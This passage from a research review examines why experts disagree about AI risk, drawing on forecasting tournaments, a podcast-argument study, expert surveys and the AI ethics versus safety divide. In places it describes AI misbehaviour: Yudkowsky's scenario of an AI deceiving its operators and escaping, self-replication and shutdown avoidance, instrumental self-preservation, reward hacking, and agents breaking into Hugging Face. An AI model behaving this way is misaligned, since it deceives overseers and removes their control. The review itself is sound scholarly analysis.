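This is stronger evidence of agreement than a long list of contributors, because each author accepted each claim. But there were only six authors, and most of their forecasts covered just a few years. Some of those forecasts are already out of date. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks AI will more likely than not outperform every human expert before 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast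 that strong AGI would probably take longer.

Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with the AI Futures Project about the longer term. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without solving alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. Someone who expects gradual change can recommend learning from each mistake, but that advice fails if change is too fast for anyone to respond.

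Both groups agree that AI beginning to improve itself would count as evidence, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if this happens. The two groups also planned to develop measurements that could show early on which future is approaching.

### Should a conference try to build consensus?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between summarising evidence and forming a consensus. In Bommasani's view, the *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence well, but no established body works to form a consensus. Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, could do this because it already brings the field together. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

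Bommasani uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988, as a model. Its scientists discuss the evidence repeatedly instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use words tied to numerical ranges of probability, describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

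For NeurIPS, Bommasani proposes a permanent working group, a special track for papers that build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The first topics would be narrow, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, and whether the computing power used to train a model is a sensible basis for deciding whether a law should cover it. Researchers disagree about both, but the answers depend heavily on technical knowledge.

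Bommasani argues that AI researchers could reach consensus despite their divisions, as climate scientists did after disagreeing vehemently, and that people with opposing views can still find common ground, such as the need for better measurements. Researchers can also agree on how to settle a question before they agree on the answer. For example, many experts think people should judge openly released models by how much risk they add to what already exists, even though they disagree about how large that added risk is.

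The joint text supports the second reply, since Bommasani's example of deep division is the gap between people who expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and those who see it as a normal technology. The climate comparison is weaker because the IPCC has produced six major assessments in 37 years, while part of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* was out of date within months. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome, though Bommasani thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

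### What consensus documents can hide

People with opposing views can sign the same sentence if it is vague enough. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Few experts would object, because that covers nearly every possibility. They add more detail with forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, but their executive summary uses "likely" and "plausible" without giving probabilities. One reader could take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 40%, and both could believe that the experts agreed with them.

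Authors can also leave out what they disagree about. Bommasani acknowledges a long-standing criticism that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to focus on expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on numbers, and to play down extreme ones. This could be a bigger problem for AI, because experts disagree most about extreme risks. Assessments also omit some subjects because of their mandates. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to focus on risks from the most advanced systems, and the UN panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI. Leaving a subject out does not mean that experts think it is unimportant.

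Neutral wording can favour one side. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which makes harm look like something machines do by themselves. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames much of the harm on design and deployment decisions. The definition may still matter more than those passages, because governments often copy definitions into laws.

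An assessment's conclusions also depend on who takes part and who pays. Governments chose the advisers who reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and the country that produces the most leading models nominated nobody. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties would be a reason to check whether researchers without them reach the same conclusions, though they would not make a finding false.

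Defenders of these documents accept that experts disagree about some things. Bommasani argues that a good process makes uncertainty and dissent visible instead of forcing agreement. Bengio and colleagues add that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they may adopt rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. They therefore need to know which claims they can already rely on, even if the list is incomplete.

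This is a good defence of the review's specific claims. When Narayanan and Lifland both contribute to a review that treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as established, a minister can reasonably accept that they happen. But this defence does little to justify using the same review to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Bommasani's proposal to survey researchers before and after a debate could show whether discussion changes what they believe or only what they are willing to sign.

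## Why do experts who know the same facts reach opposite conclusions?

Experts can accept the same facts about today's AI and still reach opposite conclusions, because those facts don't settle how systems with far greater capabilities will behave. On existential risk, they disagree mainly about predictions and causes, and less often about present facts or values. More discussion does little to bring them together. Twenty-two people with opposing views spent eight weeks in 2023 arguing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the two sides' median estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart at the end.

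### Tracing an opinion back to its premises

Koçak and colleagues looked for exactly where experts' arguments diverge. They used the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host interviews scientists, executives and writers, typically for two to three hours. Two AI models, DeepSeek and Claude, each extracted what guests said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026, and the reasons they gave. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and produced the final one. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them based on four to seven premises.

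Each premise is one of the five types described earlier, and Yampolskiy's interview contains four of them. One is the factual premise that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and another is the forecast that AI systems will eventually modify themselves. The causal premise is that such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could guarantee how it would behave. The definitional premise is that permanent control of a superintelligence is a kind of perpetual motion machine for safety. The fifth type, an evaluative premise, judges something good or bad, as when a guest says that human company is better than a chatbot's.

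People often leave premises unstated. For example, someone who warns that AI could kill everyone rarely adds that this would be bad. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in with what the speaker must believe for the argument to make sense. Speakers left 43% of their value premises unstated but only 9% of their factual ones.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two had never met. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, to look for "divergences", meaning premises that contradict each other. A root divergence does not depend on any other, while a derivative divergence would disappear if the speakers settled its root. For example, two friends may disagree about whether to hire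 a tent for a party (the derivative divergence) only because they disagree about whether it will rain (the root).

### What divides LeCun and Yampolskiy

In their interviews, LeCun concluded that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated and can be managed through gradual development, while Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. The models identified seven points on which the two diverged, three of which were root disagreements.

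| Subject | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of development | Systems will become smarter gradually | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malicious people | Forecast (root) |
| Recovery from failure | People can use good AIs against rogue ones | Existential failures allow no second chance | Causal (root) |
| Lessons of history | Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | That pattern does not apply to failures nobody can undo | Factual (root) |
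| Improving safeguards | Developers can add them at each stage | Lasting safety would need extremely complex software that never has a bug | Causal (derivative) |
| Obedience | Designers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | No method of checking can fully guarantee this | Factual (derivative) |
| Better AI | Better systems will also be easier to control | Systems that modify themselves can evade any guarantee | Causal (derivative) |
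| Best analogy | Jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades | A perpetual motion machine | Causal (derivative) |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they mostly agree about current systems. According to the models, all four of their derivative disagreements follow from the first root disagreement, which is about whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If they agreed on that, they should also agree on whether those measures would work.

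That last step is debatable, because Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still think that no amount of testing can guarantee safety forever. He and LeCun also seem to apply different standards, since LeCun asks whether people can manage the risks and Yampolskiy asks whether anyone can guarantee permanent safety. This difference is not in the models' list of divergences, although it may explain part of the dispute.

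Other pairs disagree about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that predictions of AI catastrophe are speculation because nobody can test them, and that they contradict themselves. Yudkowsky instead described a specific sequence in which an AI deceives its operators, escapes through security flaws and improves itself unobserved. The models traced the disagreement to whether such arguments make testable claims and whether they are coherent, and better forecasts of AI progress would not settle either question.

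### Where the arguments part

The mix of types of disagreement depends on the subject. The percentages below for each type are averages across pairs, and they include both root disagreements and those derived from them.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that truly contradicted each other | 82% | 37% | 26% |
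| Causal divergences | 37% | 33% | 41% |
| Forecast divergences | 25% | 51% | 10% |
| Factual divergences | 19% | 7% | 8% |
| Evaluative divergences | 16% | 9% | 33% |
| Definitional divergences | 3% | Under 1% | 8% |

Optimists and pessimists usually contradicted each other about existential risk, but most did not about jobs and relationships. For example, one person can believe both that AI companions comfort lonely people and that companies could use them to manipulate customers. Counting optimists and pessimists on jobs and relationships would therefore overstate how much they disagreed.

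Facts made up 39% of the premises in the existential-risk arguments but only 19% of the disagreements. Among root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on another disagreement, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Values made up 16% of all disagreements, but some of those disputes depended on other ones. For example, two people may differ over whether a danger justifies drastic action only because they differ over how likely it is.

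Half of the disagreements about jobs were over forecasts, often about whether new work will replace old work as it has in the past. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such benefits but valued real human interaction more, so better measurements of loneliness would not resolve their disagreement.

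Values plausibly play a larger role in the relationships debate, but this is uncertain. Evaluative premises made up 26% of all premises in these arguments and 33% of the divergences. However, the analysis covered only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither the difference for values nor the one for definitions was statistically significant.

### How far to trust the podcast study

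Two doctoral students checked the first stage of the analysis by extracting arguments from 30 summaries of guests' views and comparing their versions with the models'. Both accepted 196 of the models' 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, and neither found anything invented. However, AI models had also written the summaries, and the students did not check the later stages, in which the models found and classified disagreements.

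The evidence for those later stages is mostly that different models gave matching results. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude identified the same conflict about 74% of the time, and they classified those shared conflicts the same way in 85% of cases. Some labels are still doubtful. For example, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, predicted that society as a whole would become richer, while the investor Ray Dalio said that automation widens wealth gaps. The models labeled this a causal disagreement, although Altman's premise was a forecast. The combined share of disagreements about causes and forecasts, 62%, is therefore more reliable than either share alone.

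The number of comparisons also makes the study look larger than it is. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk came from just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so each conclusion appeared in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when calculating their margins of error, but that doesn't make one podcast's guests representative of AI experts, and some guests were not AI specialists. Two paired speakers might also have been interviewed almost eight years apart, and either could have changed their mind in that time.

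Another limit is that people do not always state their real reasons. A guest who dislikes regulation might talk about forecasts because they sound more objective than political values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what people said, but give two reasons to think they did not miss a hidden conflict over values. Their method fills in unstated premises, and a separate project that brought opposing experts together also found that disagreements about causes and forecasts mattered more than disagreements about morality.

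### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

That project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to put the two groups together in teams that competed for money, so that they would converge on good predictions.

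The experts and superforecasters did not converge. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction caused by AI, where the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Yet the two groups often made similar forecasts about the near future. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

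Results since then have not shown which group to trust about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. That counts slightly in the experts' favour on AI, but a forecaster who is right about test scores can still be wrong about what powerful systems will do.

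Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of argument. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had a dozen other subjects to discuss. When he wrote this in July 2023, the institute had already held a longer discussion of AI alone.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this follow-up, which took place in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation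 that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

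Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
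|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but mostly for reasons other than one side persuading the other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which did not count as a catastrophe if enough people survived. Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' mean fell.

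### The questions that divided them

The two sides did not disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important intellectual work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed mainly about four other questions:

- How long will it take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant area?
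- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will it remain difficult, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm and that many tasks would still require people.

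Different views about how hard it would be to kill everyone explained only a small part of the gap. Participants also estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so the two sides also disagreed about disasters that could leave billions alive.

The concerned group and the sceptics agreed more when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people deeply unhappy within a thousand years. It was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. So the sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm, and one called even a 1% chance of extinction "a high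 risk". But nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts, and people who agree on the overall probability may be imagining different harms.

### Why argument changed so little

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two sides failed to converge. In a final survey, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, with at least one important exception. The sceptics' summaries left out some concerned participants' view that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

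The sides also began with different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought that extinction would require a long series of unlikely events. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, which suggests that a more intelligent species endangers less intelligent ones. An argument that fits one side's assumptions can seem weak to someone on the other side, even if they understand it fully.

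Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that their position required this, because an unprecedented event has no past examples to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. That reply has some merit, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next two years, not the rest of the century.

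Evidence that could settle the dispute was also scarce. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

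This is partly arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without the discovery, their estimate must rise to 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Similarly, a sceptic at 0.1% can consistently see at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most evidence not to change those estimates much.

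The most useful cruxes also differed between the two sides. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened after the project ended, so asking the same people again could show whether such incidents change sceptics' minds.

Each side also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Relying on peers this way could slow persuasion if members of a group wait for one another to change their minds first.

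The choice of participants probably made agreement less likely too. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly and could explain their views well, so many had presumably already rejected the other side's main arguments. People with no settled opinion might have been easier to persuade. Scholars in other fields who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

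Koçak and colleagues are right that the project found little conflict over values, but there were few chances for it to show up because participants were estimating how likely a catastrophe was, not deciding what to do about it. Two people who agreed that the probability was 5% could still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

### Does unfamiliarity explain lower concern?

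Another possible explanation is that less worried experts know less about AI safety research. In a 2025 survey, Field tested this by asking 111 AI specialists how well they knew several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the expected tendency of advanced systems to share sub-goals such as self-preservation. For example, an AI designed to cure a disease and one designed to make money might both avoid being switched off, because neither could achieve its goal after that.

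Most respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results, 78% in the abstract), but only 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract describes those 21% as the only ones who had heard of it, although the detailed results show that others had too.

Opinions tended to cluster around two views of AI. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool were more likely to believe it would have no goals of its own, people could always turn it off, and others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The podcast guests disagreed about much the same question. Some optimists argued that AI would lack the urge to dominate because people, not evolution, design it, while many pessimists expected a superintelligence to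 pursue goals that left no room for humans.

Experts who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the "tool" view. Field asked about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

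The figures fit the opposite explanation equally well. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some go on to work on them. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the survey's few safety researchers could account for much of the difference. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

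Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Among Field's respondents, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence well, so many had evidently reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term.

Field also ran an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had an effect. This is only modest evidence against Field's explanation, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

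The adversarial collaboration is a stronger test of whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to summarise the case for concern, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity cannot explain why they remained sceptical. This finding may not apply to AI researchers who have never considered the arguments, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the institute had chosen them for their low estimates.

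Researchers could measure the effect of familiarity by offering a full course on AI safety to a random half of a group of AI specialists and comparing both halves' views several months later. If those who took the course were more concerned, that would support Field's explanation, but it would not prove that the concern was justified. People worried about AI wrote much of the literature, so the course should also include the best replies from sceptics.

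## Are researchers of present harms and of catastrophic risks really opposed?

Optimists and pessimists disagree about how dangerous AI is, but people who think it is dangerous are also divided. Researchers in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that AI already causes, while "AI safety" is best known for work on the dangers of more capable future systems. The two communities compete for money and attention, and they seldom write papers together. But many of their concerns overlap, and researchers on each side rarely attack the other in their papers.

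### What each community studies

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophical work on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2016, Amodei and five colleagues turned such worries into technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics draws on social science, critical theory and applied ethics, and concentrates on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use.

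Safety and ethics researchers often explain the same failure differently. Suppose a bank's AI unfairly refuses loans to people from one district. A safety researcher might look for a mistake in the goal developers gave the system. An ethics researcher might ask why the bank's past lending was unequal and whether applicants can appeal.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises the common habit of defining AI safety as work on catastrophe alone. Most published safety research doesn't fit that definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, nearly all of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled images that make a classifier unreliable. Other common subjects were monitoring, badly specified systems and deliberate attacks. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk fell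 into the smallest of eight categories. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical fixes.

The search method partly explains this result. The search terms included variations of "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so the search would have found many papers by engineers who don't see themselves as part of an AI safety community. It also left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong, where people often discuss catastrophic risks. The review is therefore good evidence that making AI safe involves a lot of ordinary engineering, but weaker evidence about what the people best known as "AI safety" researchers work on.

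### How the 2023 letters started a public quarrel

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the request. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of ever larger language models, and its authors objected. One of them, Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also criticised the AI Impacts survey, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

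Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied to the letter three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They accused it of fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignoring three harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing AI as if it had a mind hides the responsibility of the people who build it.

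Gebru and colleagues wanted laws instead of a pause. The laws would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate. Gebru and colleagues also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants subject to automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies use.

The letter and the reply agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both supported ways of identifying synthetic media and opposed leaving major decisions to unelected technology executives. Both also called for governments to regulate AI developers, and the letter asked governments to impose the pause if companies didn't agree to one quickly. But a pause on larger models would not have helped an artist whose work was already in a training set, and disclosure rules would not have stopped anyone from building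 a more powerful system.

The quarrel continued after the one-sentence statement on extinction that May. In an editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

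*Nature*'s complaint rests on the assumption that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. They then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from the control group's. The third experiment repeated the main tests with 4,800 people.

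| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

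These significance labels allow for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and a few would probably have seemed true by chance. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment supports the distraction claim, and it did not reappear in the third. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

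The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but they don't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open how talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

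Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at how talk of extinction affects institutions. Critics had suggested that it attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to neglect current problems. They found little support for any of these claims. For example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

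These examples count against the claim that governments had stopped dealing with present harms, but they can't show whether governments would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible, since someone focused on current harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, while someone focused on extinction might think this does little good.

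At least one influential document shows this kind of trade-off. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped subjects such as bias and privacy. But the UN's scientific panel covered human rights that year, so governments were still asking for advice on present harms. To test the claim about money, researchers would need to compare spending on both kinds of risk before and after 2023.

### Two fields that seldom work together

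Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate, using papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained both safety and ethics keywords. Among collaborations between authors with at least two papers, 83.1% were within one field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

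That 83.1% probably makes the divide look sharper than it is. The published percentages are consistent only if everyone in the calculation counts as either a safety or an ethics researcher. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller must have left them out or assigned them to one side. They also didn't compare the result with other pairs of specialisms. Experts in speech recognition and computer vision may also seldom write together, though nobody considers them opposed.

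Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they randomly shuffled the field labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network rather than the divide between the fields.

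The two groups can work separately without being hostile to each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They used a language model to judge how each paper whose full text was available dealt with the other field.

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
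|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Acknowledges it but pursues a separate agenda | 72 |
| Tries to connect the two fields' problems | 59 |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 |

Fewer than 1% of the papers attacked the other side, and nearly twice as many tried to build connections. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to try to connect the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the 95.4% as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute. That is too strong for many of these papers, since someone studying mislabelled images may have no reason to mention the dispute. Their data exclude social media, where some of the angriest exchanges take place.

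### Do experts and voters want action on both?

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 authors from leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered US voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Participants rated present and future dangers on the same scales, judging the likelihood and impact of 18 possible developments over the next decade or two, from discrimination and weaker privacy to terrorism and human extinction.

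Voters gave higher ratings than experts for likelihood and impact, but both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical harms and would do more damage if they happened. Someone who multiplies likelihood by damage could put either kind of risk first.

The researchers conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, and that their findings "effectively" nullify the debate between near-term and long-term concerns. This goes further than their data, because they never asked participants how to divide money or attention. Someone can rate two dangers as serious without wanting to spend equally on both. The expert sample is also weak, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers invited took part.

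When asked directly who should manage most of the risks, more than half of experts and more than half of voters chose international treaties and organisations over national governments or companies. Only about 15% of experts and 26% of voters chose companies.

### What they share and what they dispute

Researchers in both fields work on several of the same problems, usually for different reasons. The comparison below draws on the 3,555 papers.

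| Shared problem | Why ethics researchers study it | Why safety researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully explain how AI systems reach decisions | To hold people accountable when systems fail | To prevent failures |
| Tests give a misleading picture of AI | Systems may treat groups unfairly | Developers may miss dangerous or unreliable behaviour |
| Rules and oversight are weak | To establish who is liable for harm | To keep systems reliable throughout their use |

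Both communities also worry about concentrated power. Gebru and colleagues object to a few companies controlling AI, while some safety researchers study how AI could help a small group stage a coup. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two agendas more directly by arguing that existing systems could make other existential threats worse. For example, false information spread by AI might weaken a government's response to a pandemic.

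Researchers still disagree about the size of future risks. Gebru and colleagues called the danger from powerful AI hypothetical in 2023. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which made at least some loss of control harder to dismiss. The argument continued, though, as the UN panel and its critics disagreed about whether to blame the model or OpenAI's oversight, which is close to the old divide between safety and ethics.

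The two sides also disagree about how to use scarce attention. This is partly a dispute over how to weigh certain harm to some people now against a small chance of harm to everyone later. Roytburg and Miller say the ethics side objects to deferred justice, in which people already suffering harm must wait until speculative dangers have passed. They also describe engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to guide the design of a model.

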